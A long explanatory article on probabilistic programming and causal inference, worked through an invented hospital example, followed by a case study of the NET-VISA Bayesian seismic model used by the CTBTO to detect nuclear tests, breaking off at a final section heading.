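# Probabilistic Programming and Causal Inference for Interpretable and Reliable AI

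## What probabilistic programs and causal models are

Probabilistic programming means writing statistical models as computer programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible outputs. General-purpose algorithms then use observed data to infer the unknown quantities behind them. Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science concerned with predicting what would happen if someone changed something, such as a drug dose or an admissions rule, which a correlation alone does not reveal. The two fields have mostly separate histories, but both require a modeller to write down how the data came about before computing anything from them.

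That requirement is why some researchers see probabilistic programs and causal models as a route to AI systems whose assumptions people can read, check and correct. Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of enormous numbers of weights that training has adjusted to fit data, and people cannot learn a system's assumptions by reading its weights. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, trace the brittleness and opacity of deployed AI to the lack of an explicit language for the causal mechanisms in a system's environment. Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues, in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, argue that a neural network can fit almost anything but gives little insight into the process behind the data. They add that someone who already knows roughly what that process looks like can write a much smaller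 model with a few meaningful parameters.

### A hospital example

A small example with invented numbers is enough to show both tools. In an imaginary hospital, half the patients with some illness have it severely. Doctors give a treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 60% of the time with the treatment and 40% without it; for mild patients the figures are 90% and 80%. So the treatment raises the recovery rate in both groups. As a probabilistic program:

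```
def patient():
    severe  = flip(0.5)
    treated = flip(0.8 if severe else 0.2)
    if severe:
        recovered = flip(0.6 if treated else 0.4)
    else:
        recovered = flip(0.9 if treated else 0.8)
    return severe, treated, recovered
```

Here `flip(p)` comes out true with probability p. One run produces one patient. The code is a generative model, meaning a description of how hidden causes produce the data that people observe. A thousand runs would give, on average, these records:

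| Group | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Conditioning means restricting a distribution to the cases that agree with an observation. To condition on treatment, we discard every run in which `treated` is false. That leaves 500 patients, of whom 330 (66%) recovered. Among the 500 untreated patients, 360 (72%) recovered. The treated patients recovered less often overall, even though the treatment helps in both groups.

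Bayes' rule gives the same figure without any counting. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior, the belief before seeing the data; P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the hypothesis; and P(h | d) is the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. Before anything is known about a patient, the probability that the patient is severely ill is 0.5. If we learn that doctors treated the patient, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of recovery is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.66. Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and it lowers the treated group's recovery rate. The same rule works when the records omit severity, which then becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model that the algorithm must infer. For example, a treated patient who failed to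 recover was severely ill with probability 160/170, or 94%.

Now suppose the hospital decides to treat everyone. In the program, we replace the line that chooses the treatment with `treated = True`. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for this kind of intervention, which sets a variable to the value x from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Severity no longer affects who gets treated, so half of the treated patients are severe, as in the hospital as a whole. The recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 75%. With `treated = False` it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although in the raw records the rate is 6 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

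Written out in general, with z for severity, the two calculations are nearly identical:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The first weights each severity group by its share among patients who received treatment x, and the second by its share among all patients. The second line is the back-door adjustment formula. Its name comes from causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A back-door path leaves the treatment through an arrow that points into it; here, the path runs from treatment back to severity and then to recovery. The formula is valid when z blocks every back-door path and contains no consequence of the treatment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the idea to "direct standardization" in the epidemiology of the 1840s.

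A purely predictive learner, trained on the treatment and recovery columns, will output 66% and 72%. Both are correct forecasts for records like those in the training set, which is what training favours. For example, 66% is correct for a patient whom the doctors themselves chose to treat. A million more records would make both estimates more precise without changing them. Adding a severity column would let the learner recover the four rates in the table, but its training would not establish that they should be averaged with P(z) instead of P(z | x), or whether severity should be averaged over at all.

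Some extra columns should not be treated as confounders. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) describes a survey about aspirin and headaches that also records levels of prostaglandin, a substance through which aspirin acts. A modeller who makes prostaglandin independent of the dose, as one would with a confounder, blocks the main route by which the drug works. The numbers in the severity and prostaglandin columns could look alike, so the modeller has to know from how hospitals and pills work that severity comes before the decision to treat and prostaglandin comes after the pill.

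### What a probabilistic programming language adds

The hospital example needed no special software because it has only four groups of patients and two outcomes, but realistic models have thousands of unknowns. In an ordinary programming language, the assumptions and the algorithm for fitting them tend to get mixed together, so changing an assumption can mean rederiving the algorithm. A probabilistic programming language, or PPL, keeps the two separate. The modeller writes something like the function above and marks which values are data, and a general inference engine fits the model to them. If a doctor objects that severity is a matter of degree, the modeller changes the line for `severe` and the lines that use it, then runs the same engine again.

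The engine returns a distribution for each unknown instead of a single best value. In practice, nobody would know the 60% recovery rate for severe patients who get treatment, so it would itself be a latent variable with a prior. Its posterior would be wide after forty patients and narrow after forty thousand. Any quantity computed from the rates, including the effect of treatment, inherits the uncertainty. Blackwell and colleagues point out a side benefit, using a straight-line model as the example. A narrow range of slopes and intercepts stands out as probable if a line suits the data, but no line stands out if it doesn't.

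Programs are also made of reusable parts. `patient()` can sit inside a loop over fifty hospitals, each with its own treatment habits, and a colleague can use it without rewriting it. Programs can also express models that are hard to draw as a fixed diagram. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a casino game in which a player rolls a die and then draws as many cards as the die shows, so the number of random variables is random. With an ordinary die, one could draw a diagram with six cards and mark some as unused. With an unbounded die, the diagram would need infinitely many nodes, but a program can still describe the game using a loop.

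BUGS was the first such language to reach a wide audience. In the 1990s, it let statisticians describe a model and leave the sampling to the software. Church, from 2008, instead allowed random choices anywhere in a full programming language, so that any process a computer can simulate could serve as a model. Stan, from the 2010s, continues the BUGS approach, and Blackwell and colleagues class the two together because both restrict random choices so that a program always has a finite set of random variables. PyMC offers a similar style of modelling within Python. Pyro (2018), like Church, allows random choices anywhere in a program, and it also lets neural networks serve as components of a model. Gen (2019) is one of a group of languages with "programmable inference", which lets users tailor the inference algorithm to their own problem.

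Probabilistic programming systems use several families of inference algorithms. Exact enumeration adds up the probabilities of every possible run, as in the table above, and is practical only when there are few possibilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the possible values of the unknowns, spending time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the variant that made Stan popular, uses the slope of the posterior to take longer steps. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior, which is fast but can misstate the uncertainty. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many copies of a program side by side, dropping those that fit the data badly and duplicating those that fit well.

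### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The hospital program already contains what causal theorists call a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; a function for each explained variable that computes it from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Moving the coin flips to the top of the program puts it in this form. Each `u` is a random number between 0 and 1, and `rate` looks up the figures 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8.

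```
u1, u2, u3 = uniform(), uniform(), uniform()
severe    = u1 < 0.5
treated   = u2 < (0.8 if severe else 0.2)
recovered = u3 < rate(severe, treated)
```

This is more than a summary of the records because it includes the assumption that if someone replaces the line for `treated`, the other lines stay as they are. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy and note that it can fail. Giving a treatment deliberately may change how patients behave or how staff record the outcome, and then the line for `recovered` no longer holds.

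Pearl sorts questions about such a model into three levels.

| Level | A question about the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How do treated and untreated patients fare? | 66% and 72% recover |
| Intervention (doing) | What if the hospital treated everyone, or no one? | 75% and 60% recover |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | For what share of patients does recovery depend on having the treatment? | 15% in the model as written |

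A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show how this differs from an intervention. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player calls heads and loses. Calling tails instead of heads doesn't change the chance of winning, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that this coin landed tails, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

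The three levels can support different conclusions within one model. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not, so at the first level it looks excellent. At the second level, forcing it on everyone would leave 25% alive, against 40% if nobody took it. At the third level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, while roughly nine in ten of the untreated survivors would have died from it. All three calculations are needed to see that giving the drug to everyone would be a terrible policy but that these doctors were using it well.

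Information at one level generally does not settle the next. The hospital makes this easy to demonstrate. Swap the order of the first two choices:

```
treated = flip(0.5)
severe  = flip(0.8 if treated else 0.2)
```

Leave the recovery lines alone. The new program generates exactly the same records in the same proportions, down to every cell of the table. But in this version the treatment makes people severely ill. Setting `treated = True` gives 66% and `treated = False` gives 72%, so a hospital that believed it would withdraw the treatment. No quantity of records of this kind can tell the two programs apart. (A doctor can, by noting that severity was there first.)

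A similar change to the model shows how the second level differs from the third. Suppose the last line of the structural model becomes `recovered = u3 > 1 - rate(severe, treated)` for untreated patients only. Each patient's chance of recovery stays the same, so the records and the results of any experiment would too. But the treatment rescues 15% of patients and harms no one in the original model, while in the altered one it rescues 40% and harms 25%, which is the same net gain of 15 points.

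Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general statement, called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that for almost all structural causal models, in the measure-theoretic sense, data at one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use topology to prove a companion result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models.

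### The assumptions behind a causal estimate

Data alone cannot establish a causal effect, so a causal estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. Statisticians usually state these assumptions in the language of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with treatment, and Y(0), the result without. The effect for one patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average causal effect is the mean of that difference across patients, which is 15 percentage points in the hospital example. For any patient, one of the two values is missing. In the structural model, Y(1) is the value of `recovered` when `treated` is set to true and the `u` values are unchanged.

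Identification means showing that, under the stated assumptions, the available kind of data determines a causal quantity. Wang and colleagues list the following conditions for the back-door formula.

**Consistency** means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received the treatment is Y(1). This fails when one label covers different versions of a treatment or condition. If "treated" means a full course in one ward and a single dose in another, there is no single Y(1). The textbook example is the effect of obesity on heart disease, because people can change weight in many ways and each may affect the heart differently. A related condition, which vaccines violate, is that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

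**No unmeasured confounding** is the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would fare with or without treatment. This is written A ⊥ Y(a) | L, where A is the treatment and L the recorded characteristics. In the hospital example, the assumption holds once severity is recorded. It fails if doctors also consider how frail a patient looks and nobody records that, and the failure can't be detected from the records. A randomised experiment makes the assumption true by design, because treatment is assigned by chance, regardless of frailty.

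**Overlap**, or positivity, requires that every kind of patient sometimes receives each option. If doctors treated all the severe cases, the data would contain no untreated severe patients, whose recovery rate the formula requires. Software will often fill the gap by extrapolating from the mild cases. Unlike hidden confounding, this problem is visible in a table of the data.

Probabilistic programs can mislead here because an inference engine returns a posterior for any unknown in the model, whether or not the data can identify it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues present this as a strength of the Bayesian approach, since one can still learn something about an unidentified quantity, but they concede that the uncertainty will generally not vanish even with infinite data. If severity is missing from the hospital's files, the posterior for the treatment effect depends largely on the modeller's assumptions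 about severity, and confident priors will produce a confident answer that data from more patients cannot correct.

### Does causal inference need tools of its own?

Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this apparatus goes beyond ordinary probability. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that none of it needs to. Their main example is the aspirin survey, in which headache severity Z raises both the dose T that people take and the duration Y of the headache, and a parameter c measures how well aspirin works. They first confirm that naive conditioning is misleading, because even when aspirin has no effect (c = 0), people who took more of it have longer headaches on average.

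Their remedy is to add a second set of variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for an imagined world in which someone assigns the dose. Three assumptions link the two worlds: severity has the same distribution in both, duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both, and the assigned dose T\* does not depend on severity. The result is one joint distribution over both worlds. Ordinary conditioning on the survey then gives an expected duration proportional to (t\*)^(−c) for an assigned dose t\*. This expectation depends on the dose only through how well aspirin works. The derivation does not use the do-operator, which on this view is a convenient shorthand for building the second world out of the first. In the hospital example, one would write two functions, one for patients whom doctors chose to treat and one for patients assigned to treatment, both calling the same recovery code.

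Pearl has argued the opposite for decades. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote him as saying that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", and Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he says learning systems cannot do by association. The hierarchy theorem seems to support him. If level-one information almost never settles a level-two question, and statistics deals in level-one information, then answering level-two questions almost always requires more than statistics.

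The weak point is the second premise. By "statistical" Pearl means whatever one can define from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mean anything one can express with probabilities, including probabilities over variables that are never observed. Both sides accept that the records cannot show which of the two orderings of the hospital program is right, and that finding out requires an assumption about what stays the same under intervention. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the equivalent point about the aspirin survey in an appendix. The aspirin model's assumption that duration depends on dose and severity in the same way in both worlds is Pearl's level-two knowledge in probability notation. The theorem does not rule this out, because it limits only what follows from the observed distribution, and the two-world model assumes more than that distribution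 contains. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Mossé, Ibeling and Icard that one can always reduce causal queries to purely probabilistic ones. Ibeling and Icard also co-authored the hierarchy theorem, so the two results are presumably compatible.

So Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right on the literal question of sufficiency, and they themselves call most of the dispute semantic. But part of it is a substantive disagreement about counterfactuals. The standard structural definition carries every source of randomness over from the real case to the imagined one, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues think is too rigid. When asking how a friend's headache would have gone with a stronger tablet, one would keep her physiology fixed, but there is little reason to keep the manufacturing error in the tablet she actually swallowed. Writing out both cases lets the modeller choose which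 sources of randomness they share.

Pearl's side has its own practical advantage in the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Given a graph with some variables unobserved, algorithms built on those rules can determine whether the assumptions identify an effect and, if so, produce the formula. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues say, one could derive the same formulas from probability theory, but doing so by hand would be tedious for a graph with twenty variables.

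The statistician Andrew Gelman is often cast as Pearl's main opponent in this. In a review titled *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. But he strongly agrees with the book that causal diagrams are for showing which things affect which, and statistical models are for estimating by how much. The two tools fit together in the same way in the hospital. The order of the lines is a qualitative claim that someone has to bring from outside the data, while inference can estimate the rates. Pearl's warning still applies, more narrowly, to a system that has learned only from records. Without experiments or such a claim from another source, that system cannot build the second world, whatever notation its designers use.

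### Readable by whom, and reliable at what

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, write that causal models offer "inherently interpretable structures". A model is interpretable in this sense if a person can read and check its structure directly, without a second method to explain it afterwards. The hospital program meets this definition. How far the claim holds depends on who is reading and on what the program contains.

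A programmer can read the code. A doctor who cannot may still be able to judge its claims, such as that severity influences treatment and not the reverse, if someone explains them. A patient has less use for the code or the claims and mostly wants to know what is relevant to their own case. Size also matters, because a model with several thousand lines can be inspected in principle but may be too long for anyone to inspect in practice. The components matter too. If a modeller keeps a tidy causal graph but replaces `rate` with a neural network, readers can still see which variables influence which, but not how the quantities are calculated.

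Blackwell and colleagues observe that experts often have to read a model with the inference algorithm in mind to find out why a computation has failed, which undermines the separation of model from inference that PPLs are supposed to provide. They also report that researchers had paid very little attention to whether people can use these languages at all. The claim that anyone can check the assumptions therefore needs evidence from human readers.

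"Reliable" also covers several properties, and the hospital example shows that a model can have one and lack another. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The predictive learner, with its 66% and 72%, is perfectly calibrated but wrong about the effect of treatment, including its sign. Binkyte and colleagues therefore distinguish prediction accuracy from intervention accuracy.

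Another property is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If the hospital starts treating everyone, recovery among the treated rises to 75% while the learner still forecasts 66%, so it loses its calibration as well. A model built from the four group rates would have predicted the change.

Binkyte and colleagues generalize from cases like this, arguing that causal models hold up under shift because they rest on relationships that stay the same across settings. Some relationships do stay the same, and the four rates might carry over to a second hospital where 80% of patients are severely ill. Even then, the average effect of the treatment would be 18 points instead of 15, and treating everyone would bring recovery to only 66%. If that hospital's staff also gave the treatment less carefully, the rates would change too,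 and a causal graph copied from the first hospital would not show the change. New records from the second hospital are enough to test a forecast of recovery there, but testing the 18-point effect requires either an experiment or making the assumptions about confounding and overlap again.

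## Detecting nuclear tests with a Bayesian model of earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Underground explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do, so much of the work is listing every seismic event the network detects. Since 2018, NET-VISA, a program built around a generative model of seismic events and the stations that detect them, has helped analysts do this. Telling explosions from earthquakes is a separate step that NET-VISA does not perform.

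### From station detections to a list of events

*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes two stages of processing. At each station, software compares the average size of the latest ground motion with a longer-run average and reports an "arrival" when the ratio passes a fixed threshold. It records the arrival's time, amplitude, direction of origin and slowness, a measure of the wave's angle that roughly indicates how far it has travelled. It also estimates the type of wave, or phase. One earthquake produces many phases. P waves, which compress the rock, arrive before S waves, which shear it, and others reflect off layers deep in the Earth.

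The second stage groups arrivals from different stations into events, each with a location, depth, time and magnitude. The stations report many thousands of arrivals a day, and as many as 90% of them are false. Travel times through the Earth are also known only approximately.

The CTBTO's older software for this stage, Global Association, uses heuristic rules to cluster arrivals, then finds the location that best matches each cluster's arrival times. Its final automatic list, SEL3, misses nearly a third of the events in the magnitude range of interest, and about half of the events it lists are spurious. Analysts correct that list by hand to produce the Late Event Bulletin. Events that also meet official criteria, chiefly detection by three of the network's primary stations, go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

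Global Association uses only the stations that detected something, while human analysts also consider those that did not, as Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*. If a supposed event should have been obvious at a station that detected nothing, the analysts suspect that the software has combined unrelated arrivals. Analysts had rejected more than 58% of the automatic events in the data that Cohen and colleagues studied.

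### The generative model

NET-VISA treats the list of events as the hidden cause of the arrivals. If X is a possible list and Y is the set of arrivals that the stations reported, then

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) P(Y | X).

The prior P(X) covers how many events occur and where, and the likelihood P(Y | X) covers how stations detect them amid noise. Written like the hospital program, the model looks roughly like this:

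```
def recordings(hours):
    events = [new_event(hours) for _ in range(poisson(4.6 * hours))]
    for station in stations:
        for event in events:
            for phase in phases:
                if flip(detection_chance(station, phase, event)):
                    record(arrival(station, phase, event))
        for _ in range(poisson(false_rate[station] * hours)):
            record(false_arrival(station))
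```

Here `poisson(m)` draws a random whole number that averages m. Historically, an average of 4.6 events of magnitude 2 or more occur each hour. `new_event` draws a time uniformly from the period and a depth uniformly between the surface and 700 km. Magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which events become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

The prior on event locations mostly follows a map of past seismic events. This could be a problem for a treaty monitor, since a country could test a bomb where no earthquake has ever occurred. Arora and colleagues therefore draw 99.9% of the location prior from the map and spread the other 0.1% evenly over the globe. At worst, a location with no history has a prior density 1,000 times lower than under a uniform prior. Clear arrivals easily outweigh this reduction. In one example from Arora and colleagues, a single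 arrival at an Australian station multiplies the odds in favour of an event by more than two million.

For each detected phase, `arrival` adds a standard predicted travel time to the event's time, plus a random error r. The error has a Laplace distribution,

p(r) = exp(−|r − μ| / b) / 2b,

where μ is the usual bias for that station and phase and b is the spread. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve that Global Association's least-squares method implicitly assumes. An arrival that is several seconds off therefore counts less heavily against an event. Arora and colleagues chose it because it fitted the recorded errors. They use the same form for direction and slowness, and they let the true phase differ from the station's guess, because station software labels many other phases as P.

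`detection_chance` is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features come from the event's magnitude, its depth and its distance from the station. Many combinations of the 14 phases and about 120 seismic stations have little data, so the weights for a station with few records stay close to the average across all stations. A station with many records gets weights that depend almost entirely on its own data.

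Finally, each station produces false arrivals at its own rate. The full model also includes coda arrivals, which the sketch leaves out. These occur when the tail of a wave sets off the detector again, and they make up as many as half of all arrivals. Without coda arrivals in the model, the most probable explanation for many of them would be an event that never took place. Arora and colleagues fitted all these parameters in about an hour, using two and a half months of data with 8,313 events from the analysts' bulletin.

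### How a silent station counts as evidence

NET-VISA gives each proposed event a score, which compares the probability of the data if the event is on the list with the probability if it is not and its arrivals are false or coda arrivals. The score starts from the event's prior and multiplies it by one factor for every combination of station and phase. If the model gives a detection probability p, the factor is

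- 1 − p, if the station did not detect the phase;
- p × P(measurements | event) / P(measurements | false or coda arrival), if it did.

Suppose the prior and the arrivals at three stations give an event a score of 20 (all numbers here are invented). Three other stations were working but recorded nothing when the P wave should have reached them. For an event of this size at these distances, the model's detection probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the event was real, the probability that all three stations missed it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. If there was no event, they had nothing to detect, so the probability that they recorded no arrival from it is 1. The score falls to 20 × 0.006 = 0.12. Since this is below 1, the data are more probable without the event, and NET-VISA deletes it.

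Now suppose that the three silent stations are far away, each with a 5% chance of detecting the event. The factor is 0.95³, or about 0.86, and the score falls only to 17. Global Association would treat the two cases alike. NET-VISA could also try to keep the first event by lowering its magnitude, which makes the silence less surprising. But a weaker event should have produced smaller arrivals at the three stations that did detect it, so the lower magnitude fits those arrivals less well.

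Multiplying the factors assumes that stations miss a given event independently of one another. That assumption fails after a very large earthquake, which can raise background noise for days. Arora and colleagues say that most stations may then be almost unable to detect some aftershocks of magnitude 6. A model with detection probabilities fitted to quiet days would wrongly treat these missed detections as strong evidence against a real event.

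### An unknown number of events

We don't know how many events caused the arrivals in the data or which event caused each one, whereas every record in the hospital example belonged to a known patient. The number of variables is random, as in the casino game with an unbounded die, so a language like Stan can only approximate the model. Models that leave open which objects exist are called open-universe models.

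In 2005, Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and others introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a language designed for such models. A BLOG program can, for example, state a distribution over the number of aircraft in the sky, then describe how each one moves and produces radar blips, along with blips that come from no aircraft. In *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (2010), Arora, Russell and colleagues say that their seismic model follows this example, with events in place of aircraft and arrivals in place of blips.

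The deployed software uses inference code that its developers wrote specifically for this model, rather than a general-purpose probabilistic programming engine. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), including Arora and Russell, describe the package in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* as a physics-based probabilistic model with a "heuristic inference algorithm". NET-VISA is therefore good evidence that writing down an explicit generative model is valuable, but not that a modeller can leave inference to a general engine.

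### The search for the most probable list

NET-VISA works through the data in overlapping half-hour windows and begins by assuming that every new arrival is false or coda. It then improves this explanation with four kinds of move:

1. A birth move proposes new events. It takes an arrival, assumes that it is a P wave from the surface, and uses its slowness, direction and time to work out where and when the event happened. It tries several nearby locations, assigns whatever other arrivals fit, and keeps the best candidate if its score is above 1.
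2. An improve-arrival move reassigns an arrival to the event and phase that explain it best, or back to noise.
3. An improve-event move tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best.
4. A death move deletes any event with a score below 1.

The program repeats the two improvement moves up to 1,000 times per window, then deletes weak events and goes on to the next window. In the 2013 tests, analyzing a week of data took about four and a half days on one processor core.

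This is a greedy search, so it can stop at a good list when a better one exists. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the general method from section 1, would explore alternatives more thoroughly given enough time. Arora and colleagues report that their search was faster and more accurate than simple versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The search also returns one list instead of a posterior distribution over lists, so a user does not see close alternatives. Arora and colleagues concede that this is "not fully Bayesian in spirit", but they wanted output they could compare directly with SEL3. For one event north of New Zealand in March 2009, the model gave high scores to two separate areas. NET-VISA reported a location in one area, while the analysts chose a location near the other, about 2 degrees (roughly 220 km) from NET-VISA's.

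### Tests on recorded data

*Global Seismic Monitoring* (Arora, Russell and colleagues, 2011) reports that NET-VISA reduces missed events by around 50%, while the 2013 paper reports around 60%. The difference comes from the model, since the 2010 and 2013 papers used the same week of data from March 2009. The 50% figure is close to the result for the simpler 2010 model, and the 60% figure is for the 2013 version. The 2013 paper also reports a separate evaluation by the CTBTO's data centre. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

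| Test | Events in the analysts' bulletin | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA | Reduction in missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 model, one week of March 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 86.3% | 55% |
| 2013 model, same week | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
| Data centre's test, three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| Data centre's test, 27.5 hours after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |

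The data centre's three-month test is probably the best guide, because it was longer, it ran in near real time, and the developers did not conduct it. The week in March 2009 was a validation set, which developers normally use to make choices about a model, so some of the improvement between 2010 and 2013 may be specific to that week. In the three-month test, neither program could have found 340 of the events, because the automatic arrivals they needed were missing. Excluding those events, NET-VISA missed 55% fewer than Global Association.

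NET-VISA did not achieve these gains by listing more false events. In the three months, about half of each program's events matched the bulletin. After the Tohoku earthquake, 98% of NET-VISA's events matched, compared with 62% of Global Association's, although NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 cores to keep up with the aftershocks. The March 2009 comparison gave NET-VISA a slight advantage because Global Association's rules prevent the network's auxiliary stations from initiating an event.

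All these tests use the analysts' bulletins as ground truth, but those bulletins are incomplete. Arora and colleagues checked them against regional bulletins from much denser networks. Of 132 events in the continental United States, the Late Event Bulletin contained 3% and NET-VISA found 14%. About 90% of the events that NET-VISA reported there were in the regional bulletin, so some of its apparent false alarms elsewhere were presumably real events that the analysts had missed.

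### In operation since 2018

In January 2018, the CTBTO added NET-VISA to its operations as an extra scanner. Analysts still began with the list from Global Association, then looked through more candidates from NET-VISA and an older scanning tool. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days, two before the change and one after, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*. The Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6%, which they describe as an average of seven events a day, and the number of events analysts added through scanning rose by 17.9%.

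The 4.6% is consistent with the earlier figures because it measures something different. The offline tests compared two automatic lists, but the Late Event Bulletin also includes events that analysts find themselves, and analysts were already finding many of the events that Global Association missed. NET-VISA can add to the bulletin only events that both the old software and the analysts would have missed. It may also save analysts time on events they would have found anyway, but a count of events does not measure that.

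A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how many events the analysts would have found in the third period without the scanner. The number of SEL3 events fell slightly after 2018, which Ali and colleagues attribute to lower seismicity, so higher seismicity is unlikely to explain the increase. But the SEL3 count would not reflect a change in the number of analysts, their experience or the time they spent scanning. The analysts had the scanner throughout the third period and in neither of the first two, which is a failure of overlap. Turning the scanner off on randomly chosen days would have separated its effect from those of other changes.

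Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, found that NET-VISA outperformed Global Association but produced some events that break the official event definition criteria. Applying the criteria to its output lowered its performance by 5%. The criteria can exclude even a confirmed event. NET-VISA found a 2009 event in central Asia from four phases at three stations, and a regional bulletin confirmed it, but only one of the stations was primary. The event could not have entered the Reviewed Event Bulletin without more primary arrivals, however strong the evidence.

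Nikolova and Spiliopoulos trace the criteria to an earlier international monitoring trial, which used them to limit the load on analysts and software. The share of Late Event Bulletin events that fail to reach the Reviewed Event Bulletin rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as more stations contributed data. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos argue for revising the criteria. This seems reasonable because a count of primary stations doesn't measure how well the arrivals fit.

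Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two programs so that analysts would begin with NET-VISA's list. Shashkin and colleagues then worked on "long-term priors", which are model parameters fitted to about five to ten years of data and kept for a year or more so that results stay consistent. According to CTBTO's annual report, issued in June 2026, the commission's technical working group has accepted a proposal to have analysts start from the results of the latest version of NET-VISA with these priors. The report does not say that the switch has taken place.

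### Modelling the waveform itself

NET-VISA receives only the arrivals that station software reports, so it cannot use a wave too weak to trigger the detector. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) extends the generative model to the recorded ground motion. Its system, SIGVISA, models each incoming wave as a smooth outline that rises and decays, multiplied by a finer pattern of wiggles, and then adds background noise.

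The finer pattern contains much of the new information. Waves from neighbouring sources pass through the same rock and produce similar recordings, as five events at North Korea's nuclear test site did at one station. SIGVISA uses Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, to make nearby events produce similar patterns. This lets it detect a weak repeat event from one station's recording. Where no earlier events have been recorded, it relies on the smooth outline. Inference uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that can add and remove events, again with many moves designed for this model.

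Moore and Russell tested SIGVISA on two weeks of data from the western United States, after a magnitude 6 earthquake in Nevada in 2008. Their reference list of events came from regional networks and temporary instruments. They set SIGVISA's threshold so that about half of its reported events were real, the same proportion as in SEL3. SIGVISA then found 19.3% of the listed events, compared with 6.4% for SEL3. The analysts' bulletin contained 9%. NET-VISA found 7.3%, so its large advantage over Global Association in the global tests nearly disappeared when most of the events were too weak for the station detectors.

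This test favoured SIGVISA because most of the events were aftershocks or other repeats, and the training data included the first six hours of the aftershock sequence. Events in new places matter more for treaty monitoring. SIGVISA and SEL3 each found six of 24 events with no recorded predecessor within 50 km. Processing the two weeks of data for a single region also took 48 hours on 840 processor cores, which is a serious obstacle to running SIGVISA worldwide.

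### What analysts can inspect and overrule

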